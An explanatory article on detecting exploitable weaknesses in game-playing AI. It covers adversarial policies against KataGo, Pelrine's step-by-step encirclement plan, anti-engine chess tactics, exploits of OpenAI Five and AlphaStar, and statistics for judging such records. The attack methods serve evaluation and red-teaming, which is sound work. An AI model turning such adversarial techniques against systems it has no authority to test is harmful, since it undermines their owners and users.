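# Finding exploitable weaknesses in game-playing AI from its results against particular opponents

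## What an uneven record against one opponent could mean

Computer programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, but some of them lose repeatedly to an opponent that human amateurs can beat. The best-documented case concerns KataGo, a free Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, at a time when no publicly available Go program was stronger. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings beyond the level of any human professional, but lost to amateurs. Such results are called non-transitive because they form a loop: professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

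An uneven record against one opponent may be due to a weakness that anyone could exploit, but it may also be due to luck, a wrong rating, unusual playing conditions or an ordinary clash of styles. The results alone are not enough to tell which.

### How the programs choose their moves

Chess, Go and two-handed poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. A program that plays such a game is called an agent, and the rule it uses to choose moves is its policy. A policy assigns a probability to each legal move in every situation, so an agent may play differently in two games that reach the same position.

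*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classical design of game-playing programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible continuations, much as human players do, and an evaluation function scores each position. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also looks ahead but uses a neural network for evaluation, as does KataGo. The network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The search uses both to decide which continuation to extend next.

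The number of visits is the number of positions the search examines before a move, and more visits mean stronger play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on the board game Hex and found that a larger search during play could substantially raise a trained network's rating. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best humans. A report that someone beat KataGo therefore means little without the number of visits.

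The network learns by self-play, in games against copies of itself. In each game, the search picks better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, which makes the next round of searches stronger. This cycle can start from random play and reach superhuman strength without any human games. But the network learns mostly about positions that its own way of playing produces, so an opponent who steers the game elsewhere may reach positions that the network evaluates poorly.

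### What a rating predicts

To call a record uneven one needs an expected score. The usual source is the Elo rating, a single number for each player. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and the expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64. For a lead of 400 points the power is 10^(−1) = 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Put in terms of odds, every 400 points of lead multiply the stronger player's odds by ten.

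The residual is the actual score minus the score predicted from the ratings. Suppose an agent with a 400-point rating lead plays 20 games against one opponent and scores 8 points. Its average score is 0.40 and its predicted score was 0.91, so the residual is −0.51 per game.

### Best responses and exploitability

A rating describes results against opponents the agent has met. Game theory has separate terms for the worst opponent it could meet, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to define them. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and an agent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, loses to scissors and ties with paper, so it earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Mixing the moves can't earn more than the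 best single move. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy that scores highest against this fixed agent.

An agent that played each move a third of the time would hold every opponent to an average of exactly 0. The result that each side can guarantee itself against any opposition is the minimax value of the game, here 0. If both players choose uniformly, neither can gain by changing policy alone, and a pair of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is how much more a best response wins from an agent than perfect play by that agent would allow:

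exploitability = (best response's average winnings) − (minimax value for the opponent).

For the rock-heavy agent, this gap is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, although the agent breaks even against a uniformly random opponent. In games where the two seats differ, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calculates the gap for each seat and averages the two. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same average, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents that learn to profit from weak opponents, treats the best response's winnings as the maximum and reports each player's result as a fraction of it. Someone who plays paper half the time against the rock-heavy agent, and chooses at random otherwise, wins 0.05 a round, or half the maximum.

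The example partly explains the KataGo loop. A player can be the best response to one agent without having any general skill. Always choosing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy agent, but anyone who notices the pattern can choose scissors and win every round. The uniform player breaks even on average against everyone, including the rock-heavy agent. Timbers and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Leduc poker, a small poker game used in research, when they matched a nearly perfect agent against one they had no reason to think was strong. The nearly perfect agent won 0.72 a game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. The losing agent was slightly more exploitable than one that plays at random, but nobody could have guessed that from the match. Champions who play soundly may miss a weakness for the same reason.

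### Rival explanations of a large residual

Chance alone produces surprising records over short matches. If there are no draws, a player rated 100 Elo points above its opponent loses all three games in about one of every 21 three-game matches (0.36³ ≈ 0.047), so a search through hundreds of pairings will find some records that look alarming.

The rating may also be wrong. The opponent may have improved since its last rated games, or its rating may come from a different pool of players, and Elo ratings from separate pools are not comparable. The Elo formula can also introduce an error because it assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula requires A to beat C at 9 to 1, but real results need not follow this rule. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, constructed three-player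 cases where Elo fails although the results contain no loop. Suppose A beats both B and C in 60% of games, and B beats C in 90%. A should rank first. But B's average scores against the other two players add up to 1.3 and A's to only 1.2, so the fitted ratings put B above A and predict that A will score about 46% against B. A's true score of 60% then leaves a residual of +0.14, which makes B look unusually weak against A when the discrepancy comes from the Elo formula. Where results do contain loops, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom, so the choice of pairings can also shift a residual.

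Playing conditions can weaken the agent or change what counts as a win. An agent on a slow computer or a short clock makes fewer visits and plays below its rating. The attacker's win rate against KataGo fell from 97% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the two lower figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo still lost most games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Scoring rules can also decide who wins. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat their own version of AlphaZero at Go by refusing to pass until the board was almost full. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, but most computer Go software does not remove them.

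An uneven record may also reflect an ordinary style matchup. Bertrand and colleagues place real games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic, and give StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, as an example with cyclic parts. In such a game, one player's usual plans may do badly against another's even if neither player blunders. Analysts with a full table of results can try to separate this cyclic part from overall strength.

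An exploit is a repeatable plan that beats the agent by causing errors it would not make against ordinary play of the same strength. These errors distinguish an exploit from a style matchup.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the same two players meet again, and when somebody else takes the opponent's place.

| Explanation | The same players repeat the match | Another player takes over |
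|---|---|---|
| Chance | The residual shrinks towards zero | Scores fall near the prediction |
| Wrong rating | The residual persists until someone corrects the rating | If the opponent's rating was wrong, the residual disappears with that opponent; if the agent's was wrong, it remains |
| Playing conditions | The residual persists under the same conditions and fades under normal ones | Anyone benefits under the same conditions |
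| Style matchup | The residual persists | Players of similar style and strength share it |
| Exploit | The residual persists | Even a weaker player gains after learning the plan |

Repeating the games mainly helps rule out chance. Having a different player try the same plan is more informative, especially if the new player is given only the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned the attack from game records and then beat KataGo without a computer's help. Neither luck nor a wrong rating for the attacker could explain that result. If he had failed, the result would have been weaker evidence, because a plan may take skill to carry out.

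The explanations also overlap. The late-passing trick depends on a scoring convention, but it was also an exploit, because AlphaZero's network predicted a win until the end under the rules in force. The boundary between style and exploit is a matter of judgement. Results alone cannot settle it, so someone has to look at the moves and decide whether the agent blundered.

### Why average strength does not bound worst-case strength

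A rating is close to an average over the opponents an agent has played, while exploitability depends on the single worst possible opponent. An agent that wins every game against 999 opponents and loses every game to the thousandth scores 99.9% on average but 0% in the worst case. The winnings of any opponent tried so far therefore give only a lower bound on exploitability. A tester who tried rock and scissors against the rock-heavy agent, but never paper, would find no profit. That omission is easy to spot with three moves, but Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. For games with hidden information, Li and colleagues put the limit for computing exact best responses at about 100,000 distinct situations as a player sees them.

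Strong average play may still bring some protection, but the attack on KataGo is strong evidence against relying on it. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and in practice self-play tends to find and close the easy exploits. Some researchers have also argued that results in games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. But KataGo's years of good results against capable people were very weak evidence of safety. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before them.

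Similar weaknesses appear outside Go. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new opponent trained against each of several frozen policies. Policies from methods built for two-player learning were mostly harder to exploit than one from single-player training, but the new opponent ended with a win rate above 50% against all of them. Li and colleagues found that a gain against familiar opponents can vanish against a hostile one. Some of their agents learned to guess hidden cards or dice from an opponent's actions, which helped against the opponents they met in training. Guessing brought essentially no benefit against exact best responses in three small games, where it changed exploitability by between −0.008 and +0.059 on average (lower is better).

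Exploitability also has a limitation, which is that it doesn't measure how hard a winning line is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. The first is still the better program, since its weakness is harder to find. They therefore propose also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

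## Human players and open challenges

How hard a program is for people to beat roughly indicates how well hidden its weaknesses are. A person who beats the program can usually describe their plan, and other players can then try it. The strength of the win as evidence of a weakness depends on how many games it took and whether weaker players can repeat it.

### The encirclement plan in Go

Kellin Pelrine, who carried out the attack on KataGo by hand, is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer for non-players, puts him at about sixth amateur dan, roughly the level of an international master in chess. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo unconnected to his team and then the strongest bot available on KGS, an online Go server. Wang and colleagues report that he won 14 of 15 games against it. He also won after giving the bot 3, 5 and 9 handicap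 stones (extra moves at the start of the game). A human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent virtually every time, so an ordinary rating error can't explain Pelrine's win in the nine-stone game.

The plan depends on how capture works in Go. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it has liberties, the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Pelrine's plan has three steps:

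1. He builds a small group in an area that the program is likely to control, with barely enough eye space to survive. The program surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. He surrounds the ring loosely from the outside. His outer stones do not need eyes of their own, but they must stop the ring from connecting to the program's other stones.
3. He fills the ring's liberties. The program could often save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the outer stones, but it tends to play elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape.

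He must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his one loss to JBXKata005, he captured the ring but the bot still had enough points to win, according to *Human games*, the research team's page of game records.

In one published game, Pelrine played White against KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, a setting that even top professionals normally can't beat. He had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to fill in the missing part of the ring, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of the surrounded stones could escape. In the nine-stone game, his outer wall was full of defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but it did neither. The plan is an exploit and not just a difficult style,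 because a bot that normally plays far better than Pelrine missed defences that were easy to find.

Other people have repeated the attack on KataGo and used it against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. A member of Wang's team, commenting on the explainer, pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo at a nine-stone handicap. The attack still takes skill, and according to the explainer, most readers probably could not carry it out. Pelrine won only 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, though nine games are too few to show that Leela Zero is less vulnerable to the attack than KataGo.

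KataGo's developers started working on a fix in mid-December 2022. They set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker gradually stopped beating the new networks, but after further training the attacker won again with a slightly different version of the encirclement.

One commenter on the explainer objected to crediting human players, because Pelrine had learned the plan from the trained attacker and the search for it had used a substantial fraction of KataGo's training computation. The explainer's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer for their wins. The plan's origin is irrelevant to whether KataGo has an exploitable weakness, but it matters a great deal for judging how well people find such weaknesses unaided. The evidence on their unaided ability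 is discouraging, since KataGo's many users had apparently missed the plan for years.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave a likely reason in the same discussion. He estimated that large rings of vulnerable stones arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, and said they are rare enough in professional play to make the Go news. Someone might therefore play a thousand ordinary games against KataGo without testing it on such a position. Go players did know of narrower weaknesses in earlier programs. Some misread ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board, and others made mistakes in a complex opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Developers had already produced countermeasures to both.

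### Closed positions and fortresses in chess

Chess players found weaknesses in chess programs without help from a trained attacker. Engines of the 1990s and 2000s calculated short tactical sequences far better than any person, but they evaluated quiet positions with hand-written formulas that gave great weight to material. Players therefore aimed for closed positions, where locked pawns leave little to calculate and a good plan may take dozens of moves to work. They also used fortresses, defensive set-ups that the side with more material can't break down even though an engine's evaluation shows that side winning.

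Garry Kasparov won the third game of his 2003 match against X3D Fritz, which ended 2–2, in a closed position. He made steady progress on one side of the board while Fritz moved its pieces back and forth without a useful plan, and its operators resigned after 45 moves. Hikaru Nakamura's win over Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, is a more extreme example. In a three-minute game on the Internet Chess Club in 2008, he gave up material to lock the position completely. Rybka's evaluation showed it well ahead. A chess game can end in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Rybka damaged its own position to avoid that draw. Nakamura won after 271 moves.

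Neither game is much evidence by itself, because players tend to publish their wins and forget the fast games they lost. The moves are more convincing than the scores, because Fritz's aimless manoeuvres and Rybka's refusal of a draw followed directly from how the engines evaluated positions. The same kind of plan had also worked for other players.

These tactics rarely win games now. The leading engines have replaced hand-written formulas with neural networks, and they search much deeper. Fortresses remain more effective than closed attacks, because an engine may still show a large advantage in a position it can't win. But a fortress only saves a draw, and the human has to reach it against an opponent that makes very few mistakes.

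### OpenAI's public tests in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero. Towers guard the three lanes between the bases, and groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes. OpenAI trained two programs for the game entirely by self-play, first one for one-on-one games and then one for teams of five. Neither used search.

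According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the one-against-one bot went a week without losing to several of the best players in the world, then defeated the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage in August 2017 at The International, the game's world championship. Other players then tried unusual strategies against it, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* groups the successful ones into three types. Some players repeatedly lured newly spawned creeps away from their lane until dozens were following them around the map, and the bot eventually lost its tower by attrition. Others bought two early items that made them faster than the bot, killed it quickly, and then needed only one more kill to win. Several highly rated players hit the bot with three to five quick attacks at the start of the game.

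The creep plan is the clearest exploit of the three, because it avoids a normal fight almost entirely. The quick attacks took a lot of skill, and a strong player might have beaten a careful human opponent in the same way. OpenAI expected the repairs to resemble its fix for the "Pajkatt bug", an earlier fault named after a professional player. For the five-player game, OpenAI didn't regard such situations as exploits, and concluded that it would need a system that could cope with them.

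OpenAI Five lost to professional Dota 2 players at The International in 2018, after which OpenAI called for more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last hand-written rules. In April 2019, after eight times as much training computation, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a single match can show great skill without showing that a program can handle everything the human community might try. OpenAI (2019) therefore held OpenAI Five Arena, which let anyone who registered play the program from the evening of 18 April to the end of 21 April, and posted the results on a public leaderboard. The programmers switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so every team met the same fixed opponent.

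In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them and lost 42. People often gave up early, sometimes before the main game had begun, and OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins for its program. Excluding those games leaves 4,075 wins and 42 losses, which raises the loss rate from 0.6% to 1.0%. That rate is still very low, and it leaves out many games that people abandoned because they were losing.

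The losses were spread very unevenly. Only 29 teams won any games, and one of them won 10, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reported. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Engadget added that three other teams won three games in a row. That can't be right if Berner and colleagues counted teams the same way, because it would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams.

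Luck does not plausibly explain the top team's record. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a 24% win rate for the teams that won at least once. Even at that rate, a team would win ten particular games in a row less than once in a million attempts (0.24^10 ≈ 6 × 10^−7). The team also used the same plan throughout. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how they avoided large fights and attacked buildings in different lanes at once. They killed the opposing creeps before these could reach their own base, which mattered because the game protects buildings from attackers who arrive without creeps. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. Finally, they bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient before the program reacted.

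Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The winners' skill supports his claim that no exploit was easy. The 115 people who beat the program had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, and most of them were in the game's highest rank. However, weaker players might also have won with the ten-win plan. The right experiment would have resembled Pelrine's handicap games, but no published test gave the plan to a weaker team and counted the results.

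No such test followed, because OpenAI had already retired the program from competition. Brockman expected that more training could teach the program to deal with invisibility but would not correct its scripted parts. According to Berner and colleagues, these included the order in which heroes bought items and the control of the courier that delivers them. An opponent who exploits a scripted rule has found a real weakness in the agent, but not one produced by its training.

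### MaNa's live game against AlphaStar

In December 2018, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, won all five of its private games against Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional known as MaNa. Komincz won a sixth game the following month, during a live online broadcast.

MaNa relied mainly on a transport aircraft carrying a few strong ground units. He dropped the units at the edge of AlphaStar's base and picked them up again when its army came back to defend. AlphaStar turned most of its army around each time, although a smaller force or a few suitable defenders would have been enough. Meanwhile, MaNa built the army that won the game. Like the ten-win Dota team, he avoided a direct fight and made the program respond to threats in the wrong place.

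The result is weaker evidence than it looks because MaNa faced a different version of AlphaStar. The agents in the private games could see every visible part of the map at once, while the live agent had to move a camera around as a person does and had trained for less time with that interface. One game isn't enough to distinguish a weakness in AlphaStar's strategy from the effect of these changes. The replay is still useful because AlphaStar made the same error several times. DeepMind later trained AlphaStar in a league that included agents trained only to find faults in its main agents.

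### Overnight repairs in poker

The developers of the poker program Libratus repaired it while people were still looking for its weaknesses. In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against it over 20 days and divided $200,000 in prize money according to their results. They compared notes in the evenings and tried to agree on weaknesses to attack the next day.

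No-limit poker allows so many bet sizes that Libratus's basic strategy covered only some of them. When an opponent bet some other amount early in a hand, the program treated the bet as one of those sizes, and the error grew with the difference between the two amounts. A professional could therefore look for an amount that Libratus handled poorly and bet it repeatedly.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, described their countermeasure in *Science* in 2018. Each night a supercomputer looked for bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from those in the program's strategy. It then calculated proper responses to some of them and added these to the strategy for the next day. The program used the professionals' bets only to find where its strategy needed more detail, not to profit from their habits. Gaps that they exploited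 more often were therefore fixed sooner.

Libratus won by a wide margin, about 15 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The organisers reduced the effect of luck by dealing mirrored hands, so that the cards one professional held against Libratus went to Libratus against another. The result is therefore good evidence that four experts could not exploit the program faster than its developers could repair it. It is much weaker evidence of how exploitable Libratus was on any single day, because the professionals faced a slightly different strategy each morning.

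### A card-game bot with 468 losses

According to PlayGround.ru, a recent open challenge began when the developers of ChoomBattler, a fan-made online simulator of the Cyberpunk trading card game, noticed an account at the top of the rankings. It had 92 wins and 5 losses, nearly all from a single day without a break for sleep. The account belonged to a bot that one player had built as an experiment. The developers removed it from the rankings, renamed it The Rogue AI and let anyone play it in unranked games.

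In *This Cyberpunk TCG AI has a 97% win rate*, Self (2026) quotes the developers' Reddit explanation of their bot. The server sends the bot only what a human player could see, so it doesn't know the opponent's hand, deck or face-down cards. It learned from millions of games against itself and has never trained on games from the site. When Self wrote in November 2026, the bot had won 6,999 of 7,202 games. PlayGround.ru later reported more than 15,500 wins and 468 losses.

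Comparing the two counts gives a rough check for a spreading exploit. The bot lost 203 of the games in the first count, or 2.8%. Between the counts it lost another 265 of about 8,770, or 3.0%. If players had found a reliable plan and shared it widely, the loss rate should have risen sharply. This small increase could easily be due to chance. But a handful of players with a good plan could still be winning regularly without noticeably changing the loss rate across so many games.

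Neither report breaks the losses down by player, and that breakdown would be far more informative than the overall rate. Even a perfect bot would lose some card games because of bad hands. If the 468 losses came from 450 different people, luck would be a reasonable explanation. If one person had won 60 of 80 games, those games would be the place to look for an exploit.

### What makes a challenge informative

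These challenges amount to red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and deliberately search for failures. Differences in how the challenges are designed affect which failures they can find.

| Challenge | Who took part | Reward | Repeat attempts | Program during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | Anyone who registered | A place on a public leaderboard | Allowed for just over three days | Fixed |
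| Libratus match, 2017 | Four invited professionals | A share of $200,000, set by results | 20 days of play | Repaired each night |
| The Rogue AI, 2026 | Anyone on the site | A profile badge for one win | Allowed | No training on games from the site |

An open challenge attracts many people but may get little effort from each. The Arena's teams played 2.3 games on average, which is hardly enough to form an idea about an unfamiliar opponent, let alone test it. The winning teams played more. If they won 42 games at a rate of 24%, they played about 175 games in total, or six each. Some of that difference arises because playing more gives a team more chances to win, and winning gives it more reason to continue. Still, a limit of two games per team would have missed the most interesting opponent in the field. Invited professionals, such as those who played Libratus, put in far more effort per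 person, but four people who compare notes every evening may all pursue the same few ideas.

The reward also determines what people look for. The Rogue AI's badge requires only one win, so a player with a 3% chance in each game has about an even chance of earning it within 23 games without finding any weakness (0.97^23 ≈ 0.50). A prize for a written plan that a second player can carry out would reward exploits much more directly. KataGo's users had no comparable incentive before 2022, and players who use it for sparring or analysis have little reason to build strange rings of stones for hundreds of games.

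Players need retries to find a plan, but retries make a single win less impressive, so organisers need to log each player's losses as well as wins. Complete game records matter even more. Pelrine could learn the encirclement plan only because he had the attacker's games to study. By contrast, *Early version of an AI you can practice TFM against* (FrankJones, 2026) is a July 2026 discussion of a practice bot for the board game Terraforming Mars in which one player claims that anyone who thinks about the bot's habits will nearly always win, and mentions two losses. The claim may well be true, but nobody else can check it without a total number of games or a description of the plan.

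Keeping the program fixed makes it easier to confirm an exploit, because a second team can test the same plan against the same opponent. Repairing it during the challenge, as the Libratus team did, may produce a stronger program but makes results from different days hard to compare. Wang's team also gave the public a fixed opponent by putting its trained attacker on KGS for a month. Novices beat the attacker there, and it beat other bots with the encirclement plan, so both parts of the original finding held in public play.

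Language models now play in public arenas too, but mostly against one another. Kaggle's Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, opened with a chess tournament among general-purpose models. Such a format can rank models, but it gives nobody a reason to study one model's habits and plan how to exploit them.

Even a well-designed challenge can prove that a program has a weakness more easily than it can show that the program has none. One repeatable plan is enough, so Pelrine's games would prove a weakness even if everyone else who tried had failed. But the plan doesn't show how many other weaknesses the program has, or how often ordinary opponents would run into this one. Failing to find a weakness proves even less. The Arena's first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours after the start. If OpenAI had closed it after 400 games, the program would have finished undefeated,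 even though the plan that beat it ten times in a row would have worked just as well.

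## How many games are enough

A head-to-head record is a sample of games, and a small sample can make the difference between the players look much larger than it is. How much weight a record deserves depends on the number of games, the expected score, and how someone came to notice the record.

### Testing one record against chance

Suppose an opponent has the same chance *w* of winning each game, the games are independent and there are no draws. The number of wins in *n* games then follows the binomial distribution:

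P(exactly *k* wins) = C(*n*, *k*) × *w*^*k* × (1 − *w*)^(*n*−*k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* games are the wins. A binomial test adds up these probabilities for the observed number of wins and every higher number. The total, known as the p-value, is the probability that an opponent with win chance *w* would do at least this well by luck. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 5% as statistically significant.

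The test needs a baseline, which is the value of *w* for an ordinary opponent of the same strength, and its result can depend on the baseline chosen. The probability of two or more wins in three games is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% if the baseline is 10%, but 50% if the baseline is 50%. According to Chosun Online, the top-ranked Go player Shin Jin-seo won two of three handicap games against KataGo after putting his chance of beating it at about 10%. The p-value of his result is about 2.8% if he meant his chance in each game, but about 10% if he meant his chance of winning the whole match.

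The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the opponent's true win rate, *w*, which a p-value doesn't. Its lower limit is the value of *w* at which there is a 2.5% chance of at least the observed number of wins, and its upper limit is the value at which there is a 2.5% chance of that number or fewer. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues used them for their attacker's win rates against KataGo, and the same method applies to Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games.

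| Record | Observed win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wins in 3 games | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| Pelrine against JBXKata005, 14 in 15 | 93% | 68% to 99.8% |
| Attacker against KataGo at ten million visits, 36 in 50 | 72% | 58% to 84% |
| Attacker against KataGo at one million visits, 41 in 50 | 82% | 69% to 91% |

Two wins in three games are consistent with almost any true win rate, while Pelrine's record over 15 games rules out one below about 68%. The two 50-game samples differ by five wins, which could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that going from one million to ten million visits helped KataGo.

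### Allowing for a wrong baseline

The binomial test treats the baseline as exact, but a baseline taken from ratings is only an estimate. Under the Elo formula, an opponent rated 512 points below the agent should win 5% of games. If the true gap is 312 points, the opponent should win 14%. Playing more games doesn't solve this, because with enough games even a small error in the baseline produces a statistically significant result.

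One way to allow for rating error is to convert the lower limit of the interval into Elo points. The lower limit for Pelrine's record is 68%, the expected win rate of a player about 131 points stronger than the agent. If his expected win rate had been 5%, rating error could explain his record only if it exceeded 640 points. Two wins in three games have a lower limit of 9.4%, the expected win rate of an ordinary player rated 393 points below the agent.

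A direct baseline, meaning the results of other players of similar strength against the same agent under the same conditions, is usually better than a calculated one. It also avoids some of the problems that Hamilton and colleagues found with Elo ratings when results contain loops.

### Searching through many opponents

The binomial test works as intended when the opponent is chosen before the games. Usually, somebody notices an unusual record first and tests it afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people each play ten games against an agent, each with a 5% chance of winning any game.

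| Wins in ten games | Probability for one named player | Players expected among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1.15% | 11.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 5 or more | 0.0064% | 0.06 |
| 6 or more | 0.0003% | 0.003 |

About 12 players will win three or more games by luck, without having found a weakness. The simplest correction for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of players, so each player's record must have a p-value below 0.005%. Five wins in ten games narrowly miss that threshold, so a player needs six.

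The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times easily passes this test. If all 3,193 teams had each tried once to win ten games in a row, with a generous 24% chance of winning each game, the expected number of successes would be only 0.002.

The correction also raises the number of games needed to detect a real difference. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the difference exists. For a baseline *w*₀ and a true win rate *w*₁, a normal approximation gives the required number of games as

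*n* = [(*z*₁√(*w*₀(1 − *w*₀)) + *z*₂√(*w*₁(1 − *w*₁))) / (*w*₁ − *w*₀)]².

Here *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and *z*₂ on the power. For a one-sided 5% threshold and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842. With these values, detecting a true win rate of 15% against a baseline of 5% takes about 44 games for one named player. Correcting for 1,000 players raises *z*₁ to 3.891 and the number of games needed to about 132 per player.

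These figures are somewhat too low because the approximation is poor when wins are rare. In 44 games, the exact test requires at least six wins, and a player who wins 15% of the time reaches that only 66% of the time. The exact binomial calculation gives 52 games for the named player and about 170 after the correction.

Strong exploits can be detected in far fewer games. A player who wins 90% of the time has a 99.8% chance of winning at least six games in ten, and six wins are enough to detect the exploit even after correcting for 1,000 players. Long tests are needed for opponents who do only slightly better than expected, but a modest rating error could also explain those results.

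### Estimating the win rate of a suspect

A player picked out for a remarkable record has probably been lucky as well as good, so the observed win rate tends to be too high. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each player's estimated win rate towards the average for all players, most strongly for those with few games.

A common method starts with a prior, a distribution of win rates among players before anyone looks at a particular record. The distribution called Beta(1,19) has an average of 5%. It has the same effect on the estimate as adding one win and 19 losses to every record:

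estimated win rate = (1 + wins) / (20 + games).

Three wins in ten games become 4/30, or 13%, a sensible estimate for a player who was probably lucky. But 14 wins in 15 become 15/35, or 43%, far below the Clopper-Pearson interval's lower bound of 68%.

The second estimate is too low because Beta(1,19) makes very high win rates almost impossible. Under this prior, only about one player in 2.5 billion has a true win rate above 68%. The prior may fit ordinary players well, but an exploit can raise a player's win rate from 5% to 90% at once. The population is therefore likely to contain a large group of ordinary players and a few exploiters with much higher win rates.

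A mixture model describes the two groups separately. For example, 999 players in 1,000 might come from the Beta(1,19) group, and the other might be an exploiter whose win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The model averages the two groups' estimates, weighting each by the group's share of players and how likely that group is to produce the record. Three wins in ten games still give an estimate of 13%, but 14 wins in 15 now give 88%, and would give 82% even if only one player in a million were an exploiter.

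When a player's record is less extreme, the probability that they are an exploiter depends much more on the assumed proportion of exploiters. A player with five wins in ten games has a 5% probability of being an exploiter if one player in 1,000 is, and a 35% probability if one in 100 is. Nobody is likely to know that proportion in advance, so judging such a player takes more games.

### Stopping, learning and missing games

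A player who keeps trying until the first win will eventually get one. If the chance per game is 5%, the first win takes 20 games on average, but some players win much sooner. When each player stops at the first win and reports one win divided by the number of games played, the average reported win rate is about 16%, more than three times the true rate. Dividing everyone's total wins by their total games removes this error, provided the totals include players who gave up without a win.

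Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose a player with a 5% chance of winning each game runs a binomial test after every game and stops as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. The probability of a false alarm within 16 games is about 10%, twice the intended rate. Setting the number of games in advance avoids this.

Players also learn during a series. Someone who loses 20 games while looking for a plan and then wins nine of the next ten has an overall win rate of 30%, although the plan may work 90% of the time. Using only the last ten games would bias the estimate upward, because the tester has picked the best of the 21 runs of ten consecutive games in the series. It is better to write down the plan and then test it in a new series.

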